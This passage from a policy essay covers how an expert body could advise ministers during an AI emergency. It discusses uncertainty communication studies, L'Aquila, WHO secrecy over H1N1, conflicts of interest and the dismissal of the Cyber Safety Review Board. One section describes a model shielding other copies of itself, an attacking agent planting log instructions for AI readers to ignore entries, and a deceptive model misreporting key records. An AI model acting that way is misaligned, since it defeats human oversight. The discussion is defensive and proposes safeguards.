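The experts will have far more records than they can read by hour 12, so they will need AI systems to search, translate and summarise them. There is some evidence that such tools help. Hugging Face used AI models to analyse an attack on its systems in hours instead of days. The Cabinet Office says two British government pilot projects using frontier models helped officials find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems.

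Neither result shows that AI improves emergency advice. Hugging Face assessed its own work, and the British figure includes no estimate of how many weaknesses staff would have found without the models. AI is also well suited to finding software flaws because an engineer can test whether a flaw is real, whereas nobody can quickly test a model's claim that an agent "seems to have stopped trying to spread". For now, the tools are probably most useful for finding the 50 records that a person should read, and least useful for interpreting them.

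The AI tool that experts use may also be part of the emergency, like the model that the outside investigators at OpenAI used. Such a model might overlook evidence against itself because it shares the attacker's blind spots or is protecting other copies of itself. Its developer might also be able to see the experts' questions. Even a model that is not involved can be misled, since an attacking agent can leave instructions in its logs for any AI system reading them to ignore certain entries.

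A body can limit these risks with a few habits:

- keep tested models from at least two developers, including an open-weight model that runs on the body's own machines;
- stop using any model from a company under suspicion as soon as the emergency begins, except to study that model;
- give the tools no internet access and no power to alter the original records; and
- have people check a random sample of the results.

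If staff check 60 randomly chosen summaries and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the summaries contain one. This gives reassurance about accidental errors, but much less about a deceptive model, which could summarise thousands of routine records correctly and misreport the three that matter. Using two unrelated models and a suspicious human reader protects against this better than checking a larger sample.

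AI tools can also make one piece of evidence look like several. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a scenario in which one assistant summarises an invented missile strike, a second writes a briefing from the summary, and a third retrieves the briefing as background. An officer then sees three consistent reports of something that never happened. A similar error occurred without AI in November 1979, when American fighter aircraft took off because somebody had mistakenly transmitted a recorded exercise as a real missile attack. Built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes. An expert body that rehearses often will have many fictional emergencies in its files. It should keep them on a separate system and link every important claim in its advice to the original record.

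If the body has no model it trusts, it can still give advice on time, but with less confidence. On the page for the minister, it should then state how much of the evidence people have read, such as 4,000 of 1.2 million log entries, and how they chose which to read first.

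## Keeping the advice trusted and the body in existence

A minister who reads that people have checked only a fraction of the log entries may trust the advice less, even though the admission is honest. Honesty alone does not make advice trusted. Cash, Clark and colleagues argued in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) that expert knowledge is more likely to lead to action when it is at once salient (relevant to the decision), credible (technically sound) and legitimate (produced fairly, with respect for the people it affects and for opposing views).

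Speed mostly makes advice more relevant, since late advice is useless, but hurried experts may answer the question they know best instead of the one the minister asked. She could read an accurate page on how an agent broke into four hospitals and still not know whether to disconnect the others. Haste damages credibility when the evidence is thin. The outside investigators at OpenAI, for example, wrote their first draft from badly incomplete records. Haste also damages legitimacy when the organisers hear the company's account before the victims', or when they telephone people they already know, which is how SAGE chose its first participants in 2020.

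Experts can use new evidence to correct a technical mistake in their next update. Unfairness is harder to repair, because people who think the experts had a stake in the first answer will probably suspect the correction too. Before an emergency, a government can do most of what is needed to make advice fair, including choosing the experts, identifying their interests and deciding when the public will see their work.

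### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Officials often fear that people will stop believing experts who admit they are unsure. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. A second group also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone rated how much they trusted the number and the people who produced it. Three more online experiments varied the wording and the topic, and a fifth experiment used a live article on the BBC News website.

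Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison using Covid-19 figures in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. The table gives the change in trust, in standard deviations, compared with people who saw only the single figure. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Study | People | Range: trust in the number | Range: trust in the source | Vague statement: trust in the number | Vague statement: trust in the source |
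|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Bles, four online experiments pooled | Up to 4,249 | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| Van der Bles, BBC News | 1,531 | No significant effect | No significant effect | Not tested | Not tested |
| Kerr, 12 countries | 10,519 | −0.11 | No significant effect | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| Kerr, UK only | 2,309 | No significant effect | No significant effect | −0.25 | No significant effect |

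Giving a range therefore reduces trust in the number only slightly, and apparently does not reduce trust in the source, while a vague warning reduces trust more. Kerr's UK study is the closest to emergency advice, because half its participants read a forecast of 591 deaths a day, with a range from 371 to 1,081. The range reduced trust no more for the forecast than for a figure about the previous week.

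Newer work mostly agrees. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experiments and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the 28 found no effect. Some studies have found one, including a study cited by Kerr and colleagues in which people who saw a range for future Covid-19 deaths trusted scientists less.

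Admitting uncertainty also seems to help when the first answer turns out to be wrong, as some emergency advice will. In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns asked 2,165 British adults about a hypothetical vaccine. Some saw a single estimate of its effectiveness or safety, and others saw a range as well. Everyone then received worse results that were just inside the range. People who had seen the range for effectiveness were more willing to take the vaccine afterwards than those who had not. The difference for safety was not quite statistically significant, and the range did little to protect people's opinion of the vaccine itself. In *When evidence changes*, an experiment with 800 people by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, a fictitious health authority had to withdraw its statement that a vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. The authority lost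 less trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start.

Experts lose more credibility by contradicting each other than by giving a range. In one experiment in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, doctors' average credibility rating was 62 when their information about a medicine was ambiguous and 51 when they contradicted each other, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Recorded dissent makes disagreement visible, so it could lower an emergency body's credibility. The body should still publish dissent, because the minister may need it and a leaked disagreement would probably look worse. It can limit the loss of credibility by explaining which fact the experts disagree about, such as whether most hospitals have installed a security update, and when they expect to know.

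Trust also depends on what people already believe. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) expected that admitting uncertainty would reduce trust among readers whose beliefs the evidence supports and increase it among those whose beliefs the evidence contradicts. If so, a hedged warning about an AI model might disappoint people who already fear AI and reassure sceptics that the experts are not campaigning.

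None of these experiments tested ministers, and most used fictional communicators and measured trust within minutes. A frightened public might also react differently from paid survey volunteers. Still, the evidence gives an emergency body little reason to hide its doubts and good reason to express them in numbers, such as "about 20%, with estimates from 5 to 60%" rather than "the situation remains uncertain".

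### Advice and reassurance in L'Aquila

Small tremors had shaken L'Aquila, in central Italy, for months when the government's Major Risks Commission met there on 31 March 2009. Shortly before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, told a television interviewer that the tremors were a good sign because they were releasing energy. Seismologists do not accept that claim. Six days later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors said De Bernardinis's reassurance had persuaded residents to sleep indoors that night, according to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*.

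The meeting may have been partly for show. Rosen (2014) reports that in a wiretapped call, the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, appeared to describe it as a "media move" to calm the public. According to Physics World, the trial judge held the scientists responsible for taking part uncritically in what he called a "media operation". Bertolaso was tried separately and acquitted in 2016.

The court convicted six scientists and De Bernardinis of manslaughter in October 2012 and sentenced each to six years in prison. The charge was that they had negligently played down the risk, although many people thought the scientists were on trial for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. In November 2014, an appeal court acquitted all six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended (Mackinnon, 2014). Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals and upheld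 De Bernardinis's conviction on 20 November 2015 (*Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, Physics Today, 2015).

An AI emergency could easily produce the same confusion. A minister who wants to prevent panic might announce that experts have met and that an escaped model is under control, when the experts have said only that they can no longer see it. The body should therefore write its own public summary, and its head should not need permission to correct an official who misstates the advice. Experts should not appear at a press conference meant to reassure the public until they have agreed on what they think.

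Members also need legal protection, since six scientists spent three years either convicted or awaiting the outcome of an appeal. A government could pay members' legal costs and protect them from lawsuits over advice they gave honestly, even if it proved wrong. The protection should not cover an adviser who knowingly misleads people.

### The secret committee of 2009

The WHO's emergency committee on H1N1, then a new influenza virus, met nine times between 25 April 2009 and August 2010, according to WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee*. The WHO kept the committee members' names secret, arguing that this would protect them from outside pressure. It released the members' names and declared interests only when it declared the pandemic over on 10 August 2010 (IP-Watch's *WHO declares flu pandemic over* (2010)), more than 15 months after the first meeting.

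By then, many people suspected the drug industry of influencing the advice. Governments had bought large amounts of vaccine for a pandemic that turned out milder than they had feared. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly endorsed a report criticising the response, and the medical journal BMJ published articles on whether advisers' links to drug companies had created conflicts of interest (CIDRAP's *WHO pandemic review wraps up second meeting*). The list of names showed that some members had ties to industry. The WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, answered that she did not believe the organisation had exaggerated the threat (IP-Watch's *Chan denies pharma influence as WHO review proceeds*, 2010).

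In 2011, an independent review led by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, the WHO's advice or decisions. But it found that the WHO had failed to manage possible conflicts of interest and had not acknowledged that some of the criticism had legitimate reasons (Zarocostas, 2011, *WHO processes on dealing with a pandemic need to be overhauled*).

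The WHO thus lost trust over alleged influence that the review could not find. Secrecy made the accusation hard to answer, because outsiders could not compare the members' interests with the advice. Publishing the names would not have delayed any meetings. It might have exposed members to lobbying and abuse, as publication later exposed SAGE's scientists, so a body needs a way to protect its members without hiding their names.

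### Experts with ties to AI companies

Conflicts of interest will be harder to avoid in AI than they were in influenza. The people who understand a frontier model best often work for the company that built it, used to work there and kept shares, or receive grants or free computing from it. Even the unpaid outside investigators at OpenAI had free use of its models. A conflict can also push an expert towards alarm. An engineer might gain from a competitor's shutdown, and a researcher whose funding depends on AI being dangerous has some reason to conclude that it is.

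Suppose a roster has 40 specialists. Ten work for AI companies, 18 have shares in or funding from one, and 12 have no ties. If an emergency involved a company that six of the 18 have ties to, the three usual rules would leave very different groups.

| Rule | Who may judge the company | Who may answer technical questions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude anyone with a tie | 12 | 12 | Loses 70% of the roster, including most people who know the model |
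| Disclose ties | 40 | 40 | Readers learn about a bias but not how much to allow for it |
| Step aside when a tie is relevant | 24 | 40 | Somebody must decide which ties are relevant |

Under the third rule, the ten company employees and the six with ties to the company concerned would only answer technical questions, preferably in writing so that others can check their answers.

Excluding every expert with a conflict of interest shortens the list and so makes the body slower, even though it looks like the cleanest rule. A list of 12 will sometimes fail to supply six experts who are free, while a list of 24 almost never will. The best basic rule is therefore that everyone discloses their interests and experts step aside when they have a conflict. Full exclusion makes sense for the few permanent staff who lead the body, since they will take part in every emergency and a government can pay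 them enough to give up their shares.

Like the EU's panel, the body should settle in advance which members would step aside from matters involving each large AI company. It should also set a minimum financial interest for disqualification, so that shares worth a year's salary disqualify a member but a pension fund that holds a little of every large company does not.

Experts do sometimes step aside, as two members of Fineberg's committee did because of their links to the WHO's pandemic response. A rule requiring this fails when nearly everyone qualified has the same tie. If most specialists in a certain kind of test have worked with one company, the body may have to let one of them judge that company's test, tell readers why, and ask someone without ties to challenge the conclusion.

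### What to publish, and when

Some information would help attackers if it came out during an emergency, but much of what makes advice trustworthy would not. A body could publish in stages:

- **Before any emergency:** the names and interests of everyone on the roster, and the rules on voting and stepping aside.
- **When the minister decides, or 24 hours after she receives the advice if that is sooner:** her question, the advice with its probabilities, any dissent, and the number of advisers with ties to the company.
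- **Once a fix is in place:** how the attack worked and which systems were exposed.
- **Within 90 days:** the experts' first estimates, the evidence they used and the names of those who took part, except where release would still cause harm.
- **Possibly never:** intelligence sources, instructions for making a weapon, and the identity of an employee who reported in confidence.

The body could publish its whole roster early and name the team that gave the advice later, as a compromise between the WHO's secrecy and the exposure that SAGE's scientists suffered. Journalists could check all 40 members' interests at any time, but a criminal would not know which six to threaten during an emergency. Some readers will still want to know at once who gave the advice, so members who are willing could be named immediately.

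The 24-hour limit gives the minister time to think and prevents her from burying advice she dislikes. It may be too short if the advice would help an attacker, for example by revealing that 76 hospitals are still connected. The body could then publish a version without those details. If even that would be dangerous, somebody other than the minister, such as a retired judge with security clearance, should approve the delay and set a date to reconsider it. Otherwise a government could delay any embarrassing advice by calling it dangerous.

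### The end of the Cyber Safety Review Board's membership

A body that handles all this well can still disappear. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the US Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022, following a 2021 order from President Biden. About 15 senior officials and private security specialists served on it part-time. They chose major incidents to review, interviewed companies and researchers, and published findings and recommendations. The Board could not compel anyone to give evidence. In 2023 DHS asked Congress to put the Board into law with a limited power to do so, but Congress did not.

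| Review | Start | Publication | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log4j, a flaw in widely used software | February 2022 | July 2022 | 5 months |
| Lapsus$, a hacking group | December 2022 | August 2023 | 8 months |
| Break-in to Microsoft's email service | August 2023 | April 2024 | 8 months |
| Salt Typhoon, Chinese-linked hacking of telecoms companies | Late 2024 | Unfinished in January 2025 | – |

The Board investigated incidents afterwards, so its reviews could take months and still serve their purpose. In its Microsoft review, the Board bluntly concluded that the break-in had been preventable and that the company's security culture was inadequate. For that review, another member stood in for the deputy chair, who worked for Google, a competitor. A part-time group with industry members can evidently criticise a powerful company, at least when the company cooperates.

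On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the acting homeland security secretary ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB). His memo referred to eliminating "the misuse of resources" (The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*). The memo did not name the Board (TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*) or formally abolish it, and the department told dismissed members that they could reapply (Gizmodo's *Trump's DHS guts board investigating Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon*). But the Board had nobody left to continue its investigation of the hacking of nine telecoms companies, which it had begun only late the previous year, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

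That March, the department announced that it would close several advisory committees, including its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board (Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025)). It was carrying out a presidential order to identify unnecessary committees. A new administration is entitled to choose its advisers, and some of the committees may well have been unnecessary, but one memo removed the members of useful and useless committees alike without anyone having to assess which were useful.

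### Four kinds of protection

| Protection | What it would have changed for the Board | How a government could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| A statute | The department could not have closed it without Congress | Dismiss the members, or leave seats empty |
| Money for several years | Staff could have kept working without a new budget | Refuse to spend the money |
| Several appointing authorities | One official could not have dismissed everyone | Delay its own appointments, or challenge the law in court |
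| A second body ready to take over | Somebody could have finished the Salt Typhoon review | Close both, if it controls both |

Creating the body by statute is the obvious first step, but a statute protects the institution better than the people in it. Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, yet the board lost its quorum in January 2025 when President Trump removed three members. Since the Supreme Court's ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, even a law that forbids dismissal without cause may not protect members in the United States. A law could instead let the permanent staff keep giving advice when there are too few members to vote, provided the staff disclose the shortage.

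Multi-year funding is the cheapest of the four because it adds no spending. It keeps the contracts with the surge roster in place through a change of government. Central banks go further and earn their own income, but an advisory body with a small budget probably does not need to.

If the government, the legislature and a national science academy each chose a third of the members, no minister could replace them all. But appointments would take longer, and politicians might choose loyalists. Members should keep their seats until their successors arrive, so that a dispute over appointments does not leave the body empty when an emergency starts.

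A second body would keep advice available even if every other protection failed. A national academy or a group of universities could hold copies of the roster, contracts and procedures, and take over if the first body could not assemble a team within, say, four hours. If each body had a 10% chance of being unavailable for unrelated reasons, both would be unavailable only 1% of the time, but the reasons would often be related. The department dismissed all its committees by memo on the same day, so a reserve in the same department would have been dismissed too. The reserve should have its own legal basis and funding, and a right to the same evidence. It should also stay silent while the first body is working, so that ministers cannot choose whichever advice they prefer.

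### Protecting a body that has become useless

Strong protection could keep a body in existence after it has stopped being useful. Its specialists might know only last decade's models, or it might have advised badly in one emergency and learned nothing. Its salaries would be wasted. More seriously, ministers might rely on its poor advice, and its existence would give them an excuse not to build something better.

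A law could help by protecting the body's task more strongly than its members or methods. Members could serve three-year terms, and the body could change its roster and tools at any time. The law would protect the duty to give independent advice within a stated time, and stop a minister from dismissing members during an emergency or because she disliked their conclusions. A government could still reorganise the body, as the United States did when it changed its testing institute's name and mission, but it would have to ask the legislature first.

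The law could also expire every six years unless the legislature renewed it. Before each vote, outside reviewers would check whether the body had met its promised times in exercises, whether its probability estimates had been accurate, and whether ministers had found its advice relevant. If the body failed two exercises in a row, the review would come early.

An expiry date could let opponents end a good body by not holding the renewal vote. The law should therefore extend the body for another year if the legislature does nothing, and require a vote to close it sooner. Even after a vote to close it, the body should keep its staff until the second body has taken over the roster and the records. A majority could still repeal the whole arrangement, but it would have to do so openly, and the government would not lose its advisers immediately.
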